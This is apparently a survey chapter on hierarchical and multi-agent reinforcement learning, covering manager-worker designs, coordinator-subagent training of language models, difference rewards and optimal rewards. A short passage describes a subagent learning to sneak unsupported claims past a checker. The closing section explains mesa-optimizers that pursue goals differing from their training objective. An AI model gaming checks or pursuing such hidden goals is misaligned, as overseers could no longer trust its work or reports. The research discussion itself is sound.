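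A manager can also learn to invent subgoals instead of choosing from a list. In FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues published in 2017, the manager represents each situation as a vector and sets a direction for that vector to move in. The worker receives an extra reward equal to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the vector's actual movement. If the manager sets the direction (1, 0) and the vector moves by (3, 4), the reward is 3/5, or 0.6. A movement of (0.01, 0) would earn the maximum reward of 1, because the cosine doesn't depend on distance.

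The manager learns to issue directions that have preceded more reward than expected. The worker earns the environment's reward plus a weighted share of the extra reward, so the design relaxes reward hiding. The designers choose the weight, and the manager can change only the direction. The designers also prevent the worker's training errors from adjusting the manager's directions, because the directions might otherwise become ordinary internal signals that don't describe a goal.

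HIRO, by Nachum, Gu, Lee and Levine (2018), states subgoals in terms the designers can read, such as a change in a robot's position. Every few steps the manager issues a desired change *g*. If the worker's action then takes the robot from situation s to s′, the worker's reward is

−‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the remaining distance to the target. For example, a robot at (2, 0) with the subgoal (3, 0) has (5, 0) as its target. If its next movement takes it to (2.5, 0), it earns −2.5, and the remaining subgoal becomes (2.5, 0). The manager earns the sum of the environment's rewards between one subgoal and the next. As in feudal learning, the worker gets none of that reward, and the manager can change the target but not the formula.

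A worker with this reward may reach the commanded state in a way that harms the manager's objective. Because the reward measures only the distance to a target, a robot may push a block into the only doorway on its way there. Likewise, a search subagent rewarded for returning five sources can return five copies of the same press release. The manager can learn to avoid commands that turn out badly, but if its subgoals describe only the robot's position, it cannot order the robot to leave the block alone.

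FeUdal Networks gives the worker a share of the environment's reward, which penalises some of this damage but also gives the worker a reason to disobey whenever a quick gain is available. The relative weight of the two rewards therefore determines which failure is more likely.

### When both levels learn at once

Suppose the coordinator asks for ten sources, and an untrained searching subagent finds only four. The writing subagent can use at most four, so the answer is good and the coordinator earns 1. After training, the searching subagent finds all ten, which is an improvement by its own measure. But the writing subagent now produces a muddled answer and the coordinator earns 0, so the assistant as a whole has got worse.

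The coordinator's records are now misleading because they show that asking for ten sources earned 1, which was true only of the old subagent. This problem is called non-stationarity, which means that what a learner is learning about changes while it learns. It matters most for methods such as HIRO that save effort by learning repeatedly from stored experience.

HIRO solves this by relabeling old commands. It keeps the record of what the worker did and what the manager earned, but replaces the command with one that would make the present worker act the same way. In the example, "asked for ten, earned 1" becomes "asked for four, earned 1", which is correct for the improved worker. For each record, HIRO tries ten candidate commands: the original, the change that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the command that would make the present worker's actions best match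 the recorded ones.

The correction is approximate. An early worker may have behaved in a way that no command would now produce, so even the best of the ten candidates wouldn't make the present worker repeat it. A simpler remedy is to discard old records. Partly for this reason, Paolo and colleagues chose learning methods that use only fresh experience, although such methods generally need more of it.

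Another remedy is to make the levels learn at different speeds, so that the worker has nearly finished adapting to the manager before the manager changes again. Borkar analysed this in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997). If x stands for the worker's parameters and y for the manager's, the updates at step *n* are

- Worker (fast): x ← x + a_n × (h(x, y) + noise)
- Manager (slow): y ← y + b_n × (g(x, y) + noise)

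where h and g are the average directions in which learning moves each level, and a_n and b_n are the step sizes. Both levels converge under the following conditions:

- Each series of step sizes adds up to infinity, so learning never stalls, but the squares add up to a finite number, so the noise dies out.
- The ratio b_n/a_n shrinks to zero.
- For any fixed manager, the worker's learning settles at a single point from every starting point, and a small change in the manager moves that point only a little.
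- With the worker always at that point, the manager's learning also settles at a single point.
- The functions h and g have no sudden jumps, the noise averages zero with limited variance, and the parameters stay bounded.

Step sizes of n^(−0.6) for the worker and 1/n for the manager meet the first two conditions. The manager's steps are about 6% as large as the worker's at step 1,000 and about 0.4% as large at step one million.

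Large neural networks rarely meet the third condition, because they can settle at many different points depending on where they start. HIRO also updates its manager less often than its worker, but at a fixed ratio, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem is more useful as a reason to slow the manager down than as a guarantee. Even where it applies, it shows only that both levels eventually stop changing, and they may stop at a poor solution.

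### More than two levels

TAG, Paolo and colleagues' framework, allows any number of levels by treating each level as the environment of the one above. One of their systems has four agents at the bottom, two in the middle that each coordinate two of those, and one at the top. The top two levels each act once for every two steps of the level below.

A higher agent in TAG influences a lower one only by adding a signal to what the lower agent observes. The signal has no fixed meaning, and unlike a feudal manager, the higher agent doesn't reward the lower one for obeying it. The bottom agents earn the environment's reward, and each higher agent earns the sum of the rewards of the agents directly below it. If the bottom agents earn 1, 0, 2 and 1, the middle agents earn 1 and 3, and the top agent earns 4. The designers wrote this reward rule by hand, and no agent can change it. A lower agent therefore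 gains by responding to a signal only if doing so helps it earn the environment's reward.

To find out whether the agents used these signals, Paolo and colleagues recorded which signal most often accompanied each action of a bottom agent. In two-level systems, the pairing stayed the same over many episodes when the signal was meant for that agent, but changed from episode to episode when it was meant for another. The pairing also shifted slowly during training, so the same signal led to different actions at different times, which is an example of non-stationarity.

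Paolo and colleagues tested TAG on two simulated tasks with four agents, averaging over five training runs. In the first, the agents had to spread out to cover several targets without colliding. Only the three-level systems matched a hand-written rule. Separate learners without a hierarchy eventually did about as well as the two-level systems but needed more training, while a single learner that controlled all four bodies did worse. In the second task, the agents had to keep a load balanced. The best system on this task used learned compression to reduce the messages sent up the hierarchy to eight numbers, but the same compression hurt performance on the first task. The compression network was trained only to reproduce its input, so its training did not favor the details that mattered for the task. The researchers leave open whether learning converges in deep hierarchies.

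### Training the worker under a fixed planner

Language models can write subgoals in ordinary sentences. In *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026), a planner model writes a subgoal and an executor model chooses actions until it reaches that subgoal. The two models share the same underlying weights, but each has its own small set of additional weights that specialise it for its role.

The planner learns only by imitating expert subgoals, without earning any reward, and then stays fixed. The executor learns first from recorded actions and their rewards, and then from its own attempts. In this later stage, it imitates each action with a weight of exp(A/α), where A is how much better the action is than the executor's average in that situation, and α is a constant. If α is 1, an action with an A of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with an A of −1 counts about 0.37 times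 as much. A penalty keeps the executor close to its earlier version, which also limits how much its response to a given subgoal can change.

The table gives success rates or scores as percentages for versions based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. ScienceWorld has simulated science tasks, ALFWorld has household tasks and TextCraft has crafting tasks with recipes. "New" tasks have a structure that did not appear in training. The single agent learned through reinforcement learning that compared rewards within groups of runs. Glider is an earlier hierarchy whose later training mainly changes the planner rather than the executor.

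| System | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 25.8 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Glider | 60.5 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 9.5 |
| Multi² | 67.6 | 30.7 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 35.6 |

The hierarchy's lead over the single agent probably overstates the benefit of hierarchy. A Llama model that was only told how to reason and act scored 23.2 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, so reinforcement learning had barely helped the single agent. Park and Kwon's variations on their system give a fairer comparison, and there a single model still had a clearly lower median score than the hierarchy.

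They also varied which level learned by reinforcement learning. Results were worst when the planner used reinforcement learning and the executor used imitation. Using reinforcement learning for both gave a lower median than Multi² and much more variable results, while using imitation for both gave a competitive median but frequent failures. These results are consistent with the problem of simultaneous learning, but they don't prove that non-stationarity was the cause, because writing good subgoals may itself be hard to learn from rewards.

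Keeping the planner fixed protects the executor from changing commands, but it also prevents the planner from learning which subgoals its executor handles badly. Training the executor further helped more on new tasks than on familiar ones. Park and Kwon attribute this to mismatches between the subgoals and how the environment behaves, which the executor can learn to work around.

### Training the coordinator over frozen subagents

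*Kimi K2.5* does the opposite by training the coordinator and freezing its subagents. The Kimi Team chose this because training both levels together can be unstable, and because the final result is a poor guide to what each subagent did. An answer may be correct despite one subagent's bad searches, because another subagent compensated for them, or wrong despite several good searches. With the subagents frozen, the result is credited only to the coordinator's decisions.

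A coordinator can find a workable policy without a hierarchy by doing everything itself, a problem like that of options that grow to cover the whole task. The rewards for creating subagents and finishing subtasks, which fade out during training, address this problem. To discourage it further, the team also limits the coordinator's time, measured in critical steps. For each stage, these are the coordinator's own steps plus those of its slowest subagent. If the coordinator takes one step to send out three subagents that need 20, 30 and 50 steps, the stage takes 51 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two of 25 reduces this to 31.

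*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes this measure as a penalty for needless subagents, but the formula is more lenient. A useless fourth subagent that finishes in ten steps brings no benefit, but it isn't penalized either. The training tasks also push the agent to delegate, because the team chose wide searches and long documents that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits.

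The table compares the trained coordinator and its subagents with the same model working alone.

| Test | Single agent | Coordinator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| The team's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The coordinator's system also reached a given score on WideSearch at least three times as fast, and in some cases more than four times. However, a single agent that discards its accumulated history when the text grows too long scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, which reduces the system's lead in accuracy there from 17.8 points to 3.5. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving each subagent a short text to work with. The subagents also had a large budget. According to Moonshot AI's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, each subagent could take 100 steps on BrowseComp, while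 the coordinator could take 15. The team's own test includes tasks designed to reward dividing the work, so the large gain there is weak evidence about ordinary use.

These figures compare a whole system with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of training the coordinator. The survey on orchestration traces finds no other public industrial system whose developers disclosed training the coordinator by reinforcement learning, and notes that outsiders can't reproduce the details. It also reports that Moonshot's next version, K2.6, raised the limit from 100 subagents to 300. Outside industry, *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor over frozen subagents, rewarding both the reasoning process and the final answer. It also tries training the subagents.

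Developers can also freeze the main model and train a subagent to serve it. Jiang and colleagues describe search subagents whose reward comes from a frozen model's answers. One of these methods pays the subagent 1 if the frozen model answers correctly from the documents it found. Another pays for the improvement over an ordinary search, so the subagent earns nothing on a question that the model would have answered correctly anyway. (This resembles a difference reward, which pays a part for the change it makes to the result of the whole.)

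### Training both levels together

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) train a coordinator and a searching subagent as separate models, each with about 30 billion parameters. They argue that using one set of weights for both roles, as Wu and colleagues do, makes it harder for the model to specialise in either.

The coordinator's reward is 0.1 for correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer. The subagent's reward is 0.1 for format, 0.4 if the coordinator's final answer is correct, and up to 0.5 for the quality of its own work, as judged by another language model. Either agent earns 0 if its format is invalid. A subagent can therefore earn 0.6 for excellent work when the final answer is wrong, and 0.5 for worthless work when it is correct. Hong and colleagues consider this balance crucial. If the final answer has too much weight, a subagent that searches well is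 penalized for mistakes made elsewhere. If local quality has too much, the subagent can raise its score in ways that don't help the answer. The formula is a compromise between reward hiding and a fully shared reward, and the designers set the weights, not the coordinator.

The two levels also produce different amounts of data, because the coordinator may call the subagent twice in one run and ten times in another. The researchers run each question eight times and keep eight subagent records per run, copying some at random when there are fewer and dropping some when there are more. They compare the coordinator's reward with the average of the 8 runs, and the subagent's with the average of all 64 records. If a run contains only one call, its record appears eight times, so that call influences training as much as eight calls in another run.

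Training both levels gave better results on three web research tests than training only the coordinator, and during training both setups did better than a single agent. An earlier implementation, which used older data and didn't match the records in this way, did worse. That would be expected if stale records mislead a learner whose partner is changing, but the two implementations also differed in ways other than the age of their data.

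Hong and colleagues report these results as curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The system with two models also used 64 processors for training, compared with 32 for the single agent. The frozen subagent was also easy to beat, because the researchers had trained it only on simple questions, mainly to teach it the right format, before freezing it and moving the coordinator on to harder ones.

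### Freezing subagents or training them

Freezing the subagents gives the coordinator a stable set of tools. A brief that produced four sources last week will produce about four this week, so old records stay useful without HIRO's relabelling. But the coordinator can only work around a weakness in its subagents, for instance by sending a second searcher when the first tends to stop too early.

Training the subagents can remove the weakness, but it also changes what the coordinator's briefs do. It requires a way to judge each subagent's contribution, and any error in that judgement becomes part of what the subagent learns. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that training can still be worthwhile when the subagents start out weak. Park and Kwon's results also favour training the executors, which were small models that often issued invalid commands before training. The Kimi Team's subagents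 were already capable, which may be why their system gained from a better coordinator alone. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared the options at several levels of subagent ability.

A developer can change the subagents partway through training. The Kimi Team first trained their coordinator with small subagents to save computation, then moved to larger ones. Each set stayed frozen while in use, so the subagents' behaviour changed only at the switch. A similar switch happens when a developer upgrades the subagents of a finished system. A coordinator that learned to ask for ten sources to get four will then receive ten, and it will keep asking for ten unless its training continues.

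## When does a part's own success help the whole?

A search subagent that learns to find ten sources instead of four does better by its own measure, but the assistant's answers can still get worse. Hong and colleagues addressed this by combining a reward for the subagent's own work with one for the final answer, using weights they had to choose by judgement. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, look for a rule instead. Their theory of collectives concerns nesting by composition. The whole has an objective G, a numerical score for everything the parts do, and each part has a private objective that its learning algorithm tries to increase. The designer can choose the private objectives but not the parts' actions.

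Private objectives that add up to G can still lead to a worse result for the whole, as an example from road traffic shows. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where every driver pays 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where every driver pays 50 plus that number. With three drivers on each route, everyone pays 30 + 53 = 83. The council then opens a link road that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and neither wide one, at a price of 10 plus the number of drivers on the link. If each driver chooses the cheapest route, they settle with two on each of the three possible routes, and everyone pays 92. All six are worse off than before the road opened, but none can save money by switching alone, even though the total is still the sum of what the drivers pay. This is Braess' paradox, and it can also occur in data networks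 whose routers each send packets along the path that is best for those packets.

### Factored and learnable

Wolpert and Tumer replace "adds up to G" with a stricter condition. They call a system factored if, for every part, a change in that part's action alone raises its private objective exactly when it raises G. A part in a factored system can gain at another part's expense, but only if the whole also does better.

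The simplest factored system gives every part G itself, which is called a team game. Each part then has trouble working out how its own action affected its score, because G depends on what every part does. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, measure this difficulty with a ratio they call learnability. It divides how much a part's expected score changes when the part switches between two actions by how much the score varies because of what the other parts do. A score that depended only on the part's own action would have infinite learnability, but *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that a factored system cannot in general give all its parts such a score. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out the practical drawback that someone in a team game has to compute G centrally and send it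 to every part.

### Ten subagents and one tool

Suppose ten subagents each choose between a shared tool and other work. The tool slows down as more of them use it, so it is worth 10 − n to each of its n users. Other work is worth 1 to each subagent that does it. The total value is n(10 − n) + (10 − n), which equals (10 − n)(n + 1).

| Users of the tool | Each user's own score | Total for all ten | Change in the total when the last user joined |
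|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | +8 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | +4 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | +2 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 28 | −2 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | −6 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Subagents that learn from their own scores keep joining as long as using the tool gives them more than 1. The eighth user scores 2, and a ninth would score exactly 1, so the number of users stops growing at eight, with a team total of 18, or at nine, with a total of 10. With nine users, the team produces no more than it would if nobody used the tool.

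A subagent's own score is misleading because it is so easy to learn from. Suppose one subagent tries both actions many times while the other nine choose by tossing a coin. Using the tool raises its own score from 1 to an average of 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so it will soon prefer the tool. But using the tool lowers the team's total by 1 on average. The subagent could learn this from the total, but less easily, because the other nine make the total vary with a standard deviation of 3 or 4.2, depending on the subagent's action. If there were a hundred such teams and G were the sum of their totals, using the tool would still lower G by 1 on average, and G's standard deviation would be about 37.

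### Subtracting what would have happened

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is a difference reward (they call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film). Write G(a, o) for the whole's score when a part takes action a and the others do o, and let c be some fixed default action. The part's reward is

D = G(a, o) − G(c, o)

which is the whole's actual score minus the score it would have had if the part had taken the default. The proof that D is factored takes two lines:

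1. The second term does not contain a, so it stays the same whatever the part does.
2. A switch from a to a′ therefore changes D by G(a′, o) − G(a, o), which is exactly the change in G.

In the example, other work can be the default. A subagent that does other work then earns 0, and the nth user earns (10 − n)(n + 1) − (11 − n)n = 10 − 2n, shown in the table's last column. This equals the user's own score of 10 − n, minus the 1 it gave up by leaving other work, minus the 1 that each of the other n − 1 users loses when it joins. The fourth user earns 2 and the fifth earns 0, so the subagents stop at four or five users, and the total is 30, the highest possible.

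The subtraction also removes noise. When the other nine toss coins, a subagent needs about a third as many trials to detect its effect from D as from the team's total. With a hundred teams it needs about one three-hundredth as many, because the other 99 teams' totals cancel exactly. Any reward of the form "G minus something the part cannot affect" is factored, so the designer can subtract whatever removes the most noise. Wolpert and colleagues show that, under mild approximations, the best thing to subtract is the average of G over the part's own possible actions. In the example this halves the number of trials again, but such an average is often hard to compute.

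The default action affects how quickly the parts learn but cannot affect factoredness. Wolpert and colleagues simulated people who each choose three of four music formats and are happier when their friends choose the same ones. Setting the default to "no formats", which corresponds to the marginal contribution that economists use, worked much worse than setting it to "all four".

They also compared rewards on bin packing, where 20 learners each had to place one item so that the group filled as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, two versions used 3.3 and 3.5 bins on average with difference rewards, and both used 7.8 with a shared reward. Simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes without learning which ones work, used 6.0. The shared reward was factored but hard to learn from, and it did worse than no learning. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulated data networks, total costs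 were up to 32% higher when routers minimised their own packets' costs than when they used difference rewards. The routers with difference rewards almost always avoided Braess' paradox, although they had only rough estimates of the costs, while the other routers had data on the traffic load everywhere.

### Improvement that cannot go in circles

Game theorists have a more general account of when local improvement stops. Potential games, a class that Monderer and Shapley named in 1996, have a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential. When one player alone changes its action, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's score. If players change actions one at a time, each only to raise its own score, every change raises the potential, so they can never return to an earlier combination of actions. If the number of combinations is finite, they must eventually reach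 one where no player can raise its score by changing its action alone.

With difference rewards, G is itself a potential. Subagents that learn from their own scores are also playing a potential game. Its potential starts at 10 and changes by 9 − n when the nth user joins, so it peaks at 46 with eight or nine users. The team's total is 18 with eight users and 10 with nine. A potential ensures that the subagents' improvements eventually stop, but whether they stop at a point that is good for the whole depends on how the potential relates to G.

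Outside potential games, parts may keep adapting forever, each to raise its own reward. Suppose a writing subagent earns a reward for getting an unsupported claim past a checker, and the checker earns a reward for catching it but has time to read only the introduction or the conclusion. While the checker reads introductions, the writer learns to put the claim in the conclusion. The checker then learns to read conclusions, the writer moves the claim back to the introduction, and the checker returns to reading introductions, which restarts the cycle. Each of these four changes raises the reward of the subagent that makes it, but the full cycle leaves the assistant no better. No potential can exist here, because it would have to rise with each change and still end at its starting value.

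The guarantee also covers only changes by one part at a time. When three subagents use the tool, each of the other seven would earn a difference reward of 2 by joining. If all seven join in the same round, the tool has ten users and the total is 0. Each of the ten would then do better by leaving, and if they all leave at once, the total returns to 10 and the cycle can start again. Letting only a few subagents change in any round avoids this.

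A factored system may also fail to find the best combination of actions. For example, an assistant might score 5 when its searching and writing subagents both use an old file format, 10 when both use a new one, and 0 when only one switches. Neither subagent can improve the whole by switching alone, so both keep the old format even with perfect difference rewards. A coordinator that can order both to switch at once may therefore be worth having.

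### What a difference reward requires

Difference rewards are calculated by subtracting from G, the objective for the whole system, so someone has to know G first. If G comes from raters who prefer confident answers to accurate ones, difference rewards will teach every subagent of the research assistant to contribute to confident answers. The theory covers how to pass an objective down to the parts without distortion, but it provides no way to check whether the objective is good.

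Someone also has to compute the counterfactual, the score that the whole would have had. This is easy when all the parts act at once, as with the shared tool, but harder in a chain, where the searching subagent's results shape the draft. A second term that kept the draft as it was would still depend on the search, so line 1 of the proof would fail. Wolpert and Tumer solve this by setting everything that the action affects to a fixed value, even if the result could never occur. This requires no simulation, but it can remove too much. If the whole draft depends on the search, the counterfactual is an empty page, and the searching subagent's reward is the whole answer's score minus a constant. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that parts which affect the same things end up with practically the same reward, as if they were playing a small team game of their own.

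Teams of language models make another solution possible. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), earlier research assumed that running a counterfactual required privileged access to the environment. If a written record contains everything that determines what happens next, developers can go back to any point in it, change one message and let the team continue. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies this to a pair of models, one that thinks about a mathematical problem and one that solves it. The method compares the pair's result with the solver's result without the thinker's message. If the solver gets the right answer either way, the thinker earns no credit, whereas a shared reward would have credited it for the solver's work. This often improved the pair's results, but the gains varied across models and datasets. One weakness is that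 removing the message gives the solver an unusual input, so a wrong answer may be due to that rather than to the loss of the thinker's contribution.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes another method, which replaces or removes individual messages. The computation it needs grows with the number of messages and the length of the run, because each change requires rerunning the rest of the job. The survey found no other method that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a wider survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, only 6 of which concern several agents.

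Chance further increases the number of runs needed. Suppose the writing subagent answers correctly 60% of the time with a certain report and 50% of the time without it. In two separate runs, the version without the report will quite often do better by luck. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this problem by using the same random numbers after the change in both runs. Ideally, the two runs then differ only in the 10% of cases where the report makes the difference, so the developer needs less than a fifth as many pairs of runs to measure the effect equally well. The method needs tools that return the same result for the same request, or stored copies of their results, so a live web search would undermine it.

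Removing one agent at a time can also undervalue agents that duplicate each other. If two searchers both find the decisive document, the answer stays right when either one is removed, so both receive no credit. Some methods instead use Shapley values, which average what an agent adds over every order in which the team could be assembled. Each searcher would then receive half the credit. But Shapley values are not always factored, because part of the credit comes from hypothetical smaller teams. An agent could raise its credit by becoming more useful on its own while becoming less useful to the actual team.

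Both G and the counterfactual have to stay valid as the parts learn. A subagent that once earned 8 as the only user of the tool would earn −2 as the sixth, so its old records are out of date, like a manager's records of a worker who has since been trained. Rerunning a job measures what a message was worth to the current writer, but a retrained writer may use the message differently. Wolpert and Tumer's routers did not account for how each router's choices changed what the others learned, yet they still did well. This suggests that an approximate difference reward can be good enough, at least when a single choice has little effect on the other learners.

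### When a limited learner needs a different objective

So far the ideal has been a private objective that agrees with G about every action. But a learner with limited time, foresight or information may serve G better with an objective that sometimes disagrees with it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness used to judge its whole life. The optimal reward is the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across a given range of environments. Finding it is the optimal reward problem, the subject of Sorg's dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). This is nesting by speed, in which an outer loop chooses a reward and an inner loop learns from it.

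Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards on a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food was always in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied from life to life. The animal gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat.

The best reward was −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Once it had eaten, it received 1.0 if it was thirsty and 0.5 if it was not. Thirst therefore added a penalty of 0.04 when the animal was hungry, and every reward that outperformed the best one based on food alone included a small penalty like this. Without the penalty, the learning method would eventually have discovered that water makes eating possible, but the animal's life was too short for that. A large reward for not being thirsty did harm, because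 the animal then drank often and ate little.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan as it searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. The alternative reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. When the bird could not plan at all, it acted at random and the bonus made no difference. When it could plan eight steps ahead, it could always find its way to the worm, and no other reward could do better than the designer's objective. Between these extremes the bonus helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

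In a second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could not see a worm until it stood on the worm's square. The table shows how many worms the bird ate per 1,000 steps.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Learns from the best alternative reward | 74.5 |
| Remembers which places it has already searched | 115.3 |

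The best alternative reward put nearly seven times as much weight on the bonus as on eating. It described the designer's goal poorly but made up for most of the bird's limitations. Sorg and colleagues still used the designer's objective to choose among the rewards. A reward that suits one set of limitations may not suit another. For example, a bird that could see the worms might spend its time visiting empty corridors to collect the bonus. A developer who upgrades a learner would therefore have to search for its reward again.

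*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to teams. Each member learns its own reward as well as a plan, with the aim of making the team do better than if every member followed the shared reward. This method addresses the same weakness of team games as the difference reward, but it searches for a useful reward instead of deriving one.

### Separate drives in one body

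Different objectives can also help when the parts share a body. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an animal with four needs, such as water and warmth. Each need had a level that started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step, and the animal had to bring it to a target of 5 and keep it there. Four resources lay in different parts of a grid, so approaching one often meant leaving another. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

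The researchers compared two designs with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. The monolithic agent was one network that learned from a single reward. If dᵢ is how far need *i* is from its target, the agent earned a reward for reducing

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

The modular agent consisted of four smaller networks. All four received the same surroundings and the same four levels as input, but each learned only from its own need, with a reward for reducing dᵢ². Each network estimated the value of each of the four possible moves, and the agent added up the estimates for each move and made the move with the highest sum.

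Dulberg and colleagues varied the initial period of random moves from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did well only when this period was long. With a period of just 1 step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best monolithic agents. The researchers suggest that the modules explore for one another. When the need for water determines the move, the agent ends up in a place that the food module would not have chosen, and the food module learns what is there.

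Halfway through the animal's life, the researchers also fixed the fourth need at 20, a level the networks had never encountered. The monolithic agent lost control of the other three needs and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady. The formula for the monolithic agent's single reward may be part of the reason. When the other needs are satisfied, correcting a need that is 1 away from its target earns a reward of 1. With the fourth need stuck 15 above its target, the same correction earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. In the modular agent, the module for the corrected need still earns 1. A monolithic agent whose reward used a plain sum of the four squared distances would not have had this problem. The 2022 comparison did not include one, so the experiment may overstate the benefit of modules themselves.

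A later paper by Dulberg and colleagues, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), reports the same advantages in a wider range of environments. Modular agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew, which the researchers attribute partly to more efficient representations within the modules.

These modules learn from their own scores, as did the subagents that crowded the shared tool, but here the whole benefits. Each subagent chose its own action and ignored the effect on the others. The modules have to share every action, and the agent adds up their estimates before acting, which weighs one module's gain against another's loss. This works only as long as each module reports the reward it actually predicts for itself. If the modules were rewarded for getting their preferred action chosen, each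 could gain by exaggerating its estimates.

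## Why would a learned part pursue a different goal?

In the systems described so far, a designer chose the objective each part learned from, and a part usually went wrong because that objective was poor. But a part can also learn the wrong goal from a good objective, because training adjusts the part according to how it behaves, and the same behaviour can serve several goals.

### Two optimizers and two objectives

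In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make this argument about mesa-optimizers, which are learned parts that run their own search. They count something as an optimizer only if it searches. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search, so the optimizer was the person who looked for a design that worked.

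Training is an optimizer because it searches through a network's possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and its objective the base objective. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, for example if it compares routes through a maze before it moves. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it compares routes its mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good behaviour in training.

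The levels here are nested by speed, with the network's fast search running inside a slower training process. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a network that itself runs a search, and they warn against reading the term as a subagent hidden inside the network. The small transformers that fit examples in their input by gradient descent arguably qualify, but the safety concern is about networks that search among actions in the world.

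A simple model suggests when training would favour such networks. It measures search in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates left. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of task, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it meets a task, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then benefits from

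(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose *P* is 100 and f(x) is x². With one kind of task, the best x is 0.5, so training does nearly all the work. With ten kinds, the best x is 5, and each task gets 12.5 bits instead of the 10 it would get from a network that did no searching. With twenty or more kinds, training should spend everything on building the searcher. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it does explain why varied tasks might favour a network that plans over one that follows fixed rules.

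### What a training score leaves open

Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. (Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended.) If the network is perfectly good at pursuing its own objective, the relation between the two optimizers is

- Training: choose the weights θ that maximise the expected value of O_base(π_θ).
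- Network: choose the policy π_θ that maximises the expected value of O_mesa, given θ.

The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line. The training score depends only on the policy, so two networks that behave identically in training get identical scores even if their mesa-objectives differ.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red during training. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things both score perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the second network goes to the red objects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The lemma does not quantify how often this happens.

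More informative data doesn't always help training distinguish between goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective rewards light. The delay would let an observer work out that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a network whose goal is to press buttons and one whose goal is light would both press the button as often as they can, so they would still get the same score.

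There are also reasons to expect training to favor a wrong objective. Many objectives may fit the training data, but only a few of them match the base objective everywhere. The wrong ones can also take less computation to pursue. For example, a child who dislikes pain already has a reason to avoid stubbing her toe. If she cared only about spreading her genes, she would first have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later.

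A mesa-optimizer can even score well because of a mistaken belief. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt has only moved, then stops cleaning.

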